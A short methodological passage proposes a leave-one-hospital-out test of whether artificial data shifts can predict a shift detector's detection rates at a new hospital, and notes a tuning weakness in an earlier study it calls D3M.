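The network should choose its artificial shifts using the fourth hospital, then use them to predict the detection rates for the fifth before running the detector there. Choosing them after seeing the fifth hospital's results would repeat a weakness of the D3M study, which tuned its detector partly on shifted data. The network could repeat the test with each hospital held back in turn. The artificial shifts would be worth using only if they predicted detection rates more accurately than the average rate at the other hospitals when each was the new one.
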